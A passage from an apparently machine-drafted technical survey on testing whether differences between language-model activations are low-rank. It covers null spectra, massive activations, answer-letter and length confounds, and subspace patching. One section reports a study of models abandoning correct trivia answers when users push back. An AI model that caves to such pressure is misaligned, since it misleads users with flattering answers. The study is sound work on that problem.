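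Shuffling and sign-flipping both destroy the correlations between coordinates. This is appropriate when any correlation would be a finding, but two runs of a language model differ in correlated ways even when nothing of interest separates them. Too many directions therefore exceed the noise level estimated from shuffled or sign-flipped matrices. A better null model keeps the ordinary correlations and removes only the difference between success and failure.

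### The spectrum does not depend on which run was correct

An uncentred SVD has a more basic limit. The matrix DᵀD is the sum of dᵢdᵢᵀ over all rows, and

(−dᵢ)(−dᵢ)ᵀ = dᵢdᵢᵀ.

Swapping the labels "correct" and "incorrect" on one problem reverses the sign of its row in the difference matrix D. This leaves DᵀD unchanged, so every singular value, direction and effective rank also stays the same. A researcher could assign the labels by tossing a coin for each problem and get the same spectrum.

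In the toy example with rows (5, 3, 1), (3, 5, 1) and (4, 4, −2), swapping the labels on question 2 changes the mean difference from (4, 4, 0) to about (2, 0.7, −0.7), but the leading direction still accounts for 91% of the squared length. The uncentred spectrum therefore describes how two runs on the same problem differ, regardless of which was right. Labels affect the centred spectrum only through the mean that centring subtracts.

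Ignoring the labels also makes a shared shift harder to detect. Suppose every difference contains the same shift u plus independent noise, with 100 examples in 4,096 dimensions as before. An SVD detects the shift only if ‖u‖² exceeds 6.4s². The average dot product between different rows estimates ‖u‖² using the signs of the differences, and its standard error without a shift is only about 0.9s². The dot products would therefore clearly reveal a shift with ‖u‖² = 3s² that the SVD would miss. Randomly reversing the signs of whole rows gives a suitable null for the dot products, although it leaves the spectrum unchanged.

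For the spectrum, the fitting control is to subtract two runs with the same outcome. Let uᵢ be the shift between the average incorrect and the average correct run on problem i, and let Σᵢ⁺ and Σᵢ⁻ be the covariances of correct and incorrect runs around their averages. If the researcher samples the runs independently, dᵢdᵢᵀ has these expected values:

| Pair of runs on problem i | Expected value of dᵢdᵢᵀ |
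|---|---|
| Correct minus incorrect | uᵢuᵢᵀ + Σᵢ⁺ + Σᵢ⁻ |
| Correct minus another correct | 2Σᵢ⁺ |
| Incorrect minus another incorrect | 2Σᵢ⁻ |

Subtracting the average of the two same-outcome matrices from the matrix for mixed pairs leaves uᵢuᵢᵀ, the only part that depends on the outcome. Averaging this over problems gives a matrix whose rank is the number of directions in which success differs from failure. With limited data, some of its eigenvalues will be negative, and their size is a rough measure of the remaining noise.

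The control pairs runs that have the same outcome, so it needs at least two correct and two incorrect runs on every problem. If a model solves a problem half the time, eight samples have a 93% chance of including them. The control should use the same layer, tokens and number of pairs as the mixed comparison, which pairs correct runs with incorrect ones. If the same-outcome spectrum is just as concentrated as the mixed one, the low rank mostly reflects how any two solutions differ, for instance in method or wording. However, the control doesn't remove side effects of the outcome, such as length if wrong answers tend to be longer.

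### Do the directions come back in new data?

A researcher can test this by dividing the problems into two halves and finding the k leading directions of each. If the columns of V₁ and V₂ hold these directions, the agreement is

(1/k) × the sum of the squared entries of V₁ᵀV₂.

The agreement between the subspaces estimated from the two halves of the data equals 1 if they are identical and averages k/d if they are unrelated, which is 0.1% for five directions in 4,096 coordinates. Low agreement doesn't prove that a direction isn't real. With 100 examples in each half and ω = 100, each estimate has a cosine of 0.84 with the real direction, but the two estimates have a cosine of only about 0.71 with each other.

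Ties cause a different problem, because they make the choice among equally strong directions arbitrary. In the spectrum with shares of 64%, 16%, 8%, 4%, 4% and 4%, any of the last three directions could be ranked fourth. Even in very large samples, the agreement would be near 1 for three directions or six, but only about 0.83 for four. The number of directions needed to pass the 90% mark is therefore reproducible, even though the set of four directions is not.

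High agreement between the two halves shows that a subspace is reliable, but not that it is related to correctness, because differences in style also recur in both halves. It is therefore worth computing agreement for same-outcome pairs too.

The count should also stop growing as the researcher adds problems. Chun and colleagues note that people often judge this by eye from a plot of the count against sample size. If the count roughly doubles between 100 and 200 problems, sample size is determining it. Adding more runs of the same few problems is a weaker test, because the rows are not independent and the new rows may only repeat what those problems have in common.

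### Two measurements that seem to disagree

Two studies from 2026 differ widely on how concentrated activation differences are. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied language models that grade answers from 1 to 10. They added cues that should not affect the grade, such as a note that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful, and subtracted the original answer's activation from the altered answer's. In their spectral analysis, which covered five of the study's seven bias types, five directions held at least 83% of the variance in these differences for each type analysed.

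In *Hesitation Has a Geometry*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) steered a model during maths problems by changing its activations only at tokens where it was unsure what to write next. A small neural network, trained to order activations by this uncertainty, determines a separate change for each such token. When they decomposed 400 of these changes, they needed 32 components to explain half of the variance, or 27 with another version of the network's uncertainty measure.

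| | Xu, Li and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What each row contains | Activation with a biasing cue minus activation without it | The change that the steering method makes at one token |
| Model and layer | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 25 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, layer 19 |
| Sample | Drawn from 4,500 questions, keeping only cases with a large score shift | 400 tokens from 58 problems |
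| Centring | Yes | Not stated |
| Null spectrum | None | None |
| Result | One direction holds 39–47%, five hold 83–89%, ten hold 92–95% | 32 or 27 components hold 50% |

The choice of summary accounts for little of the gap. For the cue about reviewers, the reported shares imply a participation ratio between 3.3 and 3.6. For the steering changes, the uncentred participation ratio is a little under 20 if the changes have similar lengths. This follows from the cosines between the changes, which have a median of 0.21 and lie between 0.11 and 0.33 for the middle 80% of pairs.

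Independent noise explains neither result. It could not produce a leading direction with 39% of the variance in the judge, unless the sample were tiny. For 400 rows in the Qwen model's 1,536 coordinates, pure noise would need roughly 120 components to reach half the variance, so the steering changes are more concentrated than noise too. (The true comparison is less favourable than this, since tokens from the same problem are not independent. The median cosine was 0.34 within a problem.)

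Correlated variation is a more serious concern for the judge result. Several of the cues insert nearly the same sentence into every answer. If the judge's reaction to that sentence varies in strength, one direction can hold much of the variance even after centring, whether or not it has much to do with the score. Xu, Li and colleagues kept only cases where the score moved in the expected direction by at least two points. The cases they dropped would make a good null, because they contain the same cues without the unfair score. If the differences in those cases are equally concentrated, the low dimension comes from the reaction to the cue, and bias may be a small part of that reaction.

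Some types may also have small samples. Negative changes of tone lowered the average score by only 0.07 points, so probably few of them passed the filter. A small sample alone would make the spectrum more concentrated by capping the number of directions, but this type had the least concentrated spectrum of the five.

The steering result has a different weakness as evidence about models. Each row is a change that lowers a trained network's uncertainty score, rather than a difference between two states that the model reached by itself. Because the network is nonlinear, this change varies with the starting activation. With a differently trained network, fewer or more components might account for half the variance. We therefore cannot conclude from the numbers that biased grading is simpler inside a model than hesitation.

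Changes made for a single purpose need not share a single direction. All 400 changes were meant to lower the same score, yet the typical change had a cosine of only 0.47 with their average. Finding many directions in the gap between right and wrong answers therefore does not by itself show that the model fails in many unrelated ways.

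## Concentration that has nothing to do with the behaviour

Differences in length, final token or problem difficulty can each concentrate most of the variance between correct and incorrect runs in one or two directions. The most extreme cases come from a few coordinates that would dominate almost any spectrum.

### Massive activations

Some coordinates of the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured them in LLaMA2-7B, where the two largest average about 2,557 and −1,507, while the median coordinate has a size of about 0.2. These large values appear in fixed coordinates and at very few tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur at the first token of the text and at the first full stop or newline. In Mistral-7B, they can also occur at other punctuation and at words like "and".

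Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how extreme activation values arise. One or two early blocks add them, the residual stream carries them forward, and a few late blocks cancel them by adding nearly opposite values. The affected coordinates spike together in almost fixed ratios, so they form a single direction.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much variance lies along this direction in Pythia-160M, a small 12-layer model. They also ran the same texts through three untrained copies with random weights.

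| Where they recorded | First component, trained model | First component, untrained copies |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% | 4.5–4.9% |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 4.2–4.9% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 3.9–5.0% |
| Layers 3 to 6 | 92.4–93.3% | 3.7–4.9% |
| Layer 9 | 78.1% | 4.1–4.6% |
| Layer 11 (the last) | 64.0% | 4.1–4.4% |
| After the final normalisation | 6.0% | 3.9–4.1% |

So training creates the concentration, and the final normalisation, which rescales every vector to a standard length, removes nearly all of it. These shares are for raw activations, but taking differences often cancels the spikes. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so if two runs share a prompt, the spike at its first token is identical in both and cancels.

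Subtracting one run from the other doesn't cancel the spikes when a spike token is paired with an ordinary token. Suppose the other coordinates of a difference vector in LLaMA2-7B have a typical size of 0.5, so that together they add about 1,000 to its squared length. In a mismatched row, the two spikes add about 8.8 million. If one row in 1,000 is mismatched, that row puts about 90% of the whole matrix's squared length along the spike direction.

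Averaging over tokens doesn't prevent this if the average includes the first token and the runs have different lengths. The spike has a weight of 1/200 in the average of a 200-token run and 1/400 in that of a 400-token run. Subtracting the averages leaves a spike with a norm of 7.4, while independent noise of size 0.5 in all the other coordinates leaves a norm of about 2.8. The difference in run length alone would then account for almost 90% of the squared norm.

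A different first token can also move the spike. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B has it at the first full stop, unless the text opens with a special start marker, which then has the spike instead. If a researcher's code adds the marker in only one condition, every difference at the first full stop contains a spike. When two checkpoints are compared, the difference can contain part of a spike even if the text is identical. If further training changed the LLaMA2-7B spikes by 1%, the difference there would have a length of about 30, roughly that of an ordinary activation.

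A common remedy is to drop the first position, but Delisle and Tan found that this works only for some models:

| Model | First component, all tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Finding the spike tokens by the length of their activations is safer. In Qwen3-8B-Base, removing activations more than five times as long as the median discarded 0.8% of them and reduced the first component's share at layer 7 from 99.7% to 2.9%. The cutoff matters, because at layer 30 a cutoff of 20 times the median removed nothing and left the share at 75%.

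Researchers should remove spikes from the analysis but leave them in the running model. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four spikes to zero in LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their usual averages did not change accuracy. The spikes act like a constant that the model relies on, so a drop in accuracy after deleting a dominant direction is not evidence that the direction contains information about the answer.

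### Final tokens and answer letters

An activation at the end of an answer partly encodes the token at that position. If correct runs tend to end on one token and incorrect runs on another, the activation difference includes the contrast between the two tokens. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives some evidence that vectors taken from answer tokens combine more than one component. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, removing the component that also appears at the boundary just before the answer reduced the vectors' steering success from 0.281 to 0.208, which means that much of the effect came from the rest of the vector.

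Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse because the same few letters recur in every row. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that steering often worked better when a particular letter marked the desired answer, and that this letter varied between datasets.

Making A correct in half of the questions fixes the mean difference but not the spectrum. Suppose each row is u + w when A is correct and u − w when B is correct, where u is the effect of correctness and w the effect of the letter. The mean is u, but

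(1/n) DᵀD = uuᵀ + wwᵀ,

because reversing the sign of w leaves wwᵀ unchanged. If w is perpendicular to u and three times as long, the letter holds 90% of the squared length in a perfectly balanced dataset. The remedy is to ask each question in both orders and average the two differences before they enter the matrix, as *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) does.

The same problem arises when activations are recorded just before the model writes its letter. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked four models whether a behaviour was taboo, normal or expected in a given setting, with these labels as options A, B and C. They computed mean activation differences at the last token before the answer, then reassigned the letters and added the same vectors. With the original letters, steering raised the log-probability of the target answer relative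 to the alternative by 4.63. After reassignment, it still favoured the old letter by 3.00 to 4.13, while its effect on the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18.

The letter effect was also concentrated. Gao and colleagues found the directions that most change a model's preference between letters and kept at most 16 of them. The part of the steering vector in the subspace they span had 15.4% of the squared length and produced 96.3% of the letter effect. The rest of the vector produced 1.0%. A few directions can therefore account for nearly all of a steering effect when that effect is mostly a change in letter preference.

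Recording activations at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, reduced the letter effect from 0.218 to 0.004 on a probability scale. Vectors from another dataset, on whether actions are bad, acceptable or good, mostly followed the meaning of the options rather than the letters. A researcher has to reassign the letters to find out which of the two a vector follows.

### Length, format and difficulty

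Model activations encode token position. Delisle and Tan fitted linear regressions to middle-layer activations of eight models, and in each model the activations explained over 90% of the variance in the logarithm of token position. Differences in position alone can make the difference matrix low-rank. If each additional token moves the activation by a fixed step g, the final activations of two runs with T⁺ and T⁻ tokens differ by (T⁺ − T⁻)g. Every row of the matrix is then a multiple of g, so the matrix has rank one, whichever run was correct.

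The usual remedy is to match length distributions. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) compared benchmark questions (median length 248 characters) with ordinary user prompts (median 113). It divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drew the same number of user prompts for each, leaving 1,076 prompts on each side. To separate format from content, it also had a language model rewrite the user prompts in the style of a benchmark. After leaked wording was removed from the rewrites, a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) became more likely to label them as evaluations, although their content came from ordinary users.

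For correct and incorrect answers, difficulty is probably the most serious of these problems. If the two groups of runs come from different problems, most of the incorrect ones come from hard problems, and the leading direction may only separate hard from easy. Researchers often score a direction by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct run above a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits this score into two parts:

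pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems,

where λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs that come from the same problem. With one run per problem, λ is zero, so even a very high score says nothing about whether the direction can tell a good attempt from a bad one. A score that depends only on the problem has a within-problem AUROC of exactly 0.5.

Bulut reconstructed a published result in which activations after only four tokens seemed to predict whether a maths answer would be correct. The probe's AUROC was 0.849 when answers to all problems were pooled. Within the 22 problems that had enough correct and incorrect answers among their 256 attempts, the same probe scored 0.496, no better than chance. On 192,315 answers from DeepSeek-R1, predicting each outcome from the success of other attempts at the same problem gave an AUROC of 0.873 without using the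 answer itself.

Some signal may remain within problems. A probe that Bulut trained to ignore differences between problems reached 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of that signal came from three problems, and in two of them the failing answers were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, so length explains part of it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) likewise found that adding activations improved predictions of correctness made from the prompt alone by at most about three percentage points.

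*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found a more encouraging result when it compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question in models that reuse the same layers several times. Ranking by activations placed the correct answer higher in about 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for ranking by token probabilities and features of the question. Comparing answers to the same question is therefore a fair test that some signals pass, though it does not control for length or wording.

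### A direction for giving in to pressure

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction that separates models that give up a correct answer under pressure from models that keep it. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion. Each model answered trivia questions from a pool of 568, and a user then objected. The objection was a simple doubt, an appeal to authority, an expression of distress or an appeal to what other people think, with five wordings of each. Another language model judged whether the second answer was still correct (a hold), committed to a wrong answer (a flip) or committed to no answer (an abandonment).

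Aamir and Bin Adil recorded activations at the last token before the second answer. They subtracted hold activations from flip activations within each question and averaged the results. Only questions with both outcomes could contribute, which left 17 to 84 per model. They scored each question with a direction fitted on the others. Before collecting data, they decided that a usable direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 and a score more than two standard deviations above the average from shuffled labels. To check the method, they used it to detect whether an objection was present and got an AUROC of 1.000 in every model.

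They also searched every attention head. The last column below gives the score that the best head exceeds in only 5% of searches with shuffled labels.

| Model | Best layer | Shuffled-label threshold | Heads searched | Best head | Threshold for the best head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.678 | 0.686 | 336 | 0.742 | 0.742 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.632 | 0.580 | 336 | 0.677 | 0.678 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.617 | 0.572 | 576 | 0.706 | 0.700 |
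| Qwen 7B | 0.778 | 0.574 | 784 | 0.840 | 0.821 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.720 | 0.618 | 1,920 | 0.800 | 0.781 |
| Llama 1B | 0.569 | 0.559 | 512 | 0.645 | 0.649 |
| Llama 3B | 0.655 | 0.603 | 672 | 0.650 | 0.655 |
| Llama 8B | 0.710 | 0.602 | 1,024 | 0.716 | 0.701 |

The best head beat the best layer in seven of the eight models, but this is weak evidence that heads are the better place to look, because a search over hundreds of candidates would mostly produce the same result. In Qwen 7B, the best head could easily reach an AUROC of 0.80 even with random labels. Qwen 3B's best head exceeded the threshold by only 0.006, and the model's three surviving heads were scattered across layers 2, 29 and 35, as one would expect from chance.

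Aamir and Bin Adil describe five further hazards that changed their results:

1. Numerical precision. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic changed the judged outcome in about one episode in ten.
2. Counting abandonments as flips. In Qwen 1.5B, 37 questions flipped only under simple doubt and 15 only under distress, a ratio of 0.41 for distress to doubt. With abandonments included, the ratio became 1.47, which reverses the conclusion.
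3. Wording. Some objections left out any request to reconsider, and models replied to the framing instead, for example by explaining that they have no friends. Such replies made up 50% to 99% of apparent abandonments, depending on the model.
4. Software. The program used for editing activations made Llama 8B repeat itself endlessly in 13% of episodes, against under 1% with ordinary software.
5. Thresholds that assume well-behaved noise. Two standard deviations above the mean came to 0.924 for Qwen 7B's best head, far above the 0.821 needed to correct for the whole search. This rule rejected the best heads of Qwen 7B, Qwen 14B and Llama 8B, although all three passed the search-corrected test.

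In Qwen 7B, 57% of the heads in the first layer exceeded their own shuffled-label thresholds, compared with 25% in the middle third of the model. First-layer heads have mixed information between tokens only once, so they can hardly encode whether the model is about to give in. The likely cause is that each pair compared responses to differently worded objections. Each model saw each type of objection only once per question, so a flip and a hold on the same question followed different types in all 1,499 pairs.

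To test how much this mattered, Aamir and Bin Adil computed a separate direction for each type of objection, without matching questions. All 46 cosines between these directions were positive, and in the three models that passed the two conditions they ranged from 0.10 to 0.74. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because question difficulty could push all of these directions the same way. The directions also resembled the original one, which does control for the question, with cosines of 0.28 to 0.81. But the two calculations share some episodes, so shared noise may explain part of the agreement.

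The strongest surviving result is in Qwen 7B, where twelve heads passed the search-corrected threshold. Removing the direction from every layer reduced flips on new questions from 17.8% to 13.0%, with a 95% interval for the change of −8.3 to −1.2 points. Removing the corresponding direction had no detectable effect in Qwen 1.5B, where the direction beat shuffled labels but fell short of 0.70, or in Llama 8B, where it scored 0.710. The Llama score is the best of about 30 layers, with no correction for choosing among them, so it might fall below 0.70 on new data. Qwen 14B also passed, but Aamir and Bin Adil did not test removal there. Beating shuffled labels is clearly not enough for a direction to affect flips, but one success in three models is weak evidence for any particular threshold.

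### An order of checks

Spikes can hide every other problem, so it makes sense to deal with them first.

1. Normalise. Rescale every activation to the same length before subtracting, then recompute the spectrum.
2. Drop dominant coordinates. Remove the few coordinates with the largest squared differences, along with any tokens whose original length was more than about five times the median. If the leading direction's share collapses, it came from spikes.
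3. Match tokens and length. Use the same first token and the same kind of final token in both conditions, average over both orders of any answer letters, and pair runs of similar length on the same problem.
4. Correct for search. Shuffle the outcomes within each problem, repeat the whole search over layers and heads, and compare the real best score with the best shuffled ones. This works for scores such as AUROC, while the uncentred spectrum needs the comparison with same-outcome pairs.
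5. Repeat at layer 0. If both runs end on the same token, their embeddings there are identical, apart from position vectors in models that add them. Any difference after the first layer comes from the surrounding text and its length. A direction that separates the outcomes as well there as in the middle of the model probably reflects wording.

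## Testing whether the directions carry the behaviour

A small subspace can pass every check for artefacts and still have no effect on the model's answers. A spectrum measures only how much activations vary along a direction, but the direction's effect also depends on how strongly the output responds to that variation.

### Variance and sensitivity

Suppose an output is a weighted sum of two uncorrelated coordinates, y = s₁x₁ + s₂x₂. Its variance is s₁²Var(x₁) + s₂²Var(x₂), so each coordinate contributes its variance times its squared sensitivity:

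| Coordinate | Variance | Sensitivity | Contribution to output variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 90 | 0.1 | 0.01 × 90 = 0.9 |
| x₂ | 10 | 3 | 9 × 10 = 90 |

PCA would rank x₁ first, with 90% of the variance, although it produces only 1% of the variation in the output.

Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, found that 2 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions held 90% of the residual stream's variance after block 3. Salfati then kept only the leading directions in blocks 3 to 8 and measured perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step.

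| Dimensions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |

Keeping only the top two would presumably be at least as bad, since the eight include them.

Massive activations probably explain much of this result. If they hold about 97% of the variance, as Delisle and Tan found in GPT-2, a subspace that captures 99% of the total can still miss a third of the remaining 3%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the share of variance a subspace captures can be misleading, but weaker evidence that ordinary high-variance directions are unimportant.

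In Mistral 7B, Salfati compared the 128 leading PCA directions after block 15 with the 128 directions that best predict the output of the last block. The two sets overlapped by 4%, compared with about 3% for two unrelated subspaces of this size. Salfati found the predictive directions with canonical correlation analysis, which doesn't account for how much each direction varies, so some disagreement with PCA is unsurprising. Salfati also reports that sensitivity is about equal across all 768 dimensions of GPT-2. This is hard to reconcile with the other results, because equal sensitivity would mean that ranking directions by variance also ranks them by importance.

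Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied larger models. In ten instruction-tuned models, the direction that raises the score of the predicted token lay on average 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variance. This is only slightly closer than a random direction, which would lie about 89 degrees from any one axis. Yet disrupting the highest-variance directions changed the output immediately. Disrupting the next group changed it several tokens later, and the low-variance remainder was also necessary for normal output. High variance therefore doesn't show whether a direction affects behaviour.

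### What carries over to differences

These studies decomposed whole activations. Subtracting paired runs cancels much of the topic and many of the spikes, so figures like the 4% overlap may not hold for difference matrices. The argument about sensitivity does carry over. Let g be the gradient of the output, for example of the log odds of the right answer over a wrong one. Restoring a direction v (of length one) in example i changes the output by approximately

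(g·v)(v·dᵢ),

which is the sensitivity along v times the size of the difference along v. Added up over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects give g·dᵢ, the effect of restoring the whole difference. Some of them can be negative.

Under this formula, restoring only each row's component along the mean difference recovers 100% of the average effect whenever every example has the same gradient and the average effect is not zero, however widely the rows are scattered. Take the toy rows (5, 3, 1), (3, 5, 1) and (4, 4, −2), and suppose g is (1, 0, 0) for all three. Restoring the whole differences raises the output by 5, 3 and 4, an average of 4. Each row's component along the mean difference is (4, 4, 0), so restoring only that raises the output by 4 every time. A high average recovery from the mean difference is therefore weak evidence of low rank, and researchers should also check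 recovery example by example.

### Keep, remove and patch

Let the columns of U be k perpendicular directions of length one, let P = UUᵀ be the projection onto their subspace, and let μ be an average activation. Researchers use four related interventions:

| Intervention | New activation | Evidence if performance is high afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the subspace | μ + P(h − μ) | The subspace is sufficient, with average values elsewhere |
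| Remove the subspace | h − P(h − μ) | The subspace is not necessary |
| Patch the subspace | h_weak + P(h_strong − h_weak) | The subspace is sufficient, with the weak run's values elsewhere |
| Patch everything else | h_weak + (I − P)(h_strong − h_weak) | The subspace is not necessary for recovery |

Using the average μ matters because setting a component to zero instead can break the model, as it did with massive activations. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) takes μ from neutral text that contains none of the tested tasks. It scores the keep-only test on a scale where 0 is chance accuracy and 1 is the unmodified model's accuracy. The smallest rank found to reach a chosen score is only an upper bound on the rank needed, since the search may have missed a smaller subspace.

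A direction can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, or the reverse. Suppose a model answers correctly if either of two directions has the strong run's value. Patching one of them into the weak run closes the whole gap, but removing one from the strong run does no harm because the other remains. If the model instead needs both directions, removing either one makes the answer wrong, and patching in only one recovers nothing. Steering that raises maths scores and rank-one training that recovers most of a gain are evidence that a direction is sufficient, but they don't show that it is necessary.

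To measure recovery properly, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Find the directions on one set of problems.
2. On a second set, measure the strong run, the weak run, and the weak run with the whole activation patched. If the whole patch recovers little, a subspace of it is unlikely to explain the gap.
3. Patch the first k directions for k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and plot the recovery fraction against k.
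4. Repeat this with several random subspaces of each size, including patches rescaled to the same length as the real ones.
5. Patch everything except the chosen subspace.
6. Choose k and confirm the result on a third set.

The recovery fraction divides by the gap between strong and weak accuracy, so that gap must be large relative to its standard error. With 400 problems and accuracies near 50%, each accuracy has a standard error of 2.5 points. If the errors are independent, a gap of five points has a standard error of 3.5 points, which makes the recovery fraction almost meaningless. Unlike cumulative explained variance, the recovery fraction can fall as k grows, because an added direction may move the output back towards the weak run.

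In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) carried out most of this sequence, though on a small recurrent network that predicts the motion of two colliding objects. They changed one object's velocity, recorded how the network's 192-coordinate hidden state changed, and applied an uncentred SVD to 1,024 such differences. They confirmed that adding the whole difference produced the correct future motion, then added a low-rank patch once and let the network predict 12 further steps.

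Ranks 1 and 2 failed criteria that Liu and Chen had set in advance, while rank 4 passed. They did not use the spectrum to choose the rank. They then froze the procedure and trained three new networks. Rank 4 passed both test conditions in two of them and one condition in the third, while random changes of equal length failed in all three. Liu and Chen don't conclude that the network's state is four-dimensional, because the patch quickly affects the rest of the hidden state. Patches for changes in position failed the controls, so the result may not extend beyond velocity.

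### What a random subspace controls for

A random subspace of equal rank can be a very weak baseline. Five random directions among 4,096 capture on average 0.12% of a difference's squared length, so a patch using only those directions is about 3.5% as long as the full difference. A patch that small would probably have no effect, even if the real directions had no special role. Rescaling the random patch to the length of the real one removes the real patch's advantage in length.

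A researcher can also draw the random directions from the span of the differences. *ReQOR* (2026) does this in a study of hidden behaviours that appear only when a model's weights are stored at lower precision. It compares the 32 leading directions with the 32 weakest and with 32 random ones from the same span, averaging the random results over five draws. All three subspaces contain real differences, so rank alone can't explain why one works better.

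*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on Llama-3-8B with several controls. The researchers gave the model prompts with 12 examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, and made weak versions by breaking the relation, for instance by shuffling the answers. They then patched activations at layer 30, near the end of the model.

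| Patch | Accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 0% |
| 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole activation | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| None, on the intact prompt | 66.0% | 100% |

The subspace and its complement recover less accuracy separately than together. This can happen because accuracy has a threshold, and an answer may need both parts to cross it.

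In a separate test, Tang and colleagues inserted activations from one relation into prompts for another. The answer followed the inserted relation in 58.8% of cases when they used the fitted subspace, 2.3% with a random subspace of equal rank, and 3.3% with a subspace from an unrelated task. Without any patch, the answer matched that relation in 2.5% of cases. The unrelated-task subspace is a better control than the random one because it contains directions that the model uses.

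These results are strong evidence that the subspace affects the answer, but weaker evidence that it represents the relation. Tang and colleagues fitted the subspace using the correct targets. Labels that only distinguish 34 relations could give at most 34 directions, so a 73-dimensional subspace must contain something more, probably information about individual answers. Patching that information into a late layer would naturally restore the answers.

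### A patch that works by an unusual route

A subspace patch can succeed through a route that the model doesn't normally use to compute its answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network of three hidden neurons. For an input x, the neurons have values (x, 0, x) and output weights (0, 2, 1), so the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x. The first neuron is disconnected because its output weight is 0. The second is dormant because its value is always 0, although changing that value would change the output. Only the third carries the input to the output.

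We run the network on input 1 and patch in values from a run on input 5. The two runs' hidden states differ by (4, 0, 4).

| Patched direction | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the difference has a component of 4/√2 along the patched direction, which comes entirely from the disconnected neuron. Adding that component raises each of the first two neurons by 2, and the output weight doubles the second neuron's change. The patch works perfectly, even though patching either neuron alone has no effect.

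Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences with the recipient's name. For example, if Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, the answer is "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the answer in the desired way. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the log odds of the right name over the wrong one, so at 100% the two names are equally likely on average.

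| Patch | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later weights can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction eliminated most of its effect, but the same removal left the residual-stream direction's effect nearly unchanged. Patching the whole MLP slightly helped the right answer. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion.

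Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and point out that even the third neuron fails the test of removing the disconnected part. The part of (0, 0, 1) that the output weights can read is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. This number depends on scaling. If the vector is first rescaled to length one, the patch gives 5, but so does the readable part of the misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and the third neuron only 20%. The test therefore fails to single out the misleading direction in the toy network, with or without rescaling.

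Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels "misleading" and "faithful" are somewhat arbitrary in the toy network, because rotating the hidden layer makes the misleading direction the faithful one. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix separate parts of the model, so the labels are less arbitrary there.

The two groups also disagree about the GPT-2 evidence. The MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components may contribute to the answer, so one that moves the log odds halfway matters even if it rarely changes the answer. This seems right for measuring a component's contribution, but a claim to have recovered a capability needs evidence of changed answers. Wu and colleagues also object that in another experiment, on factual recall,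 each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts.

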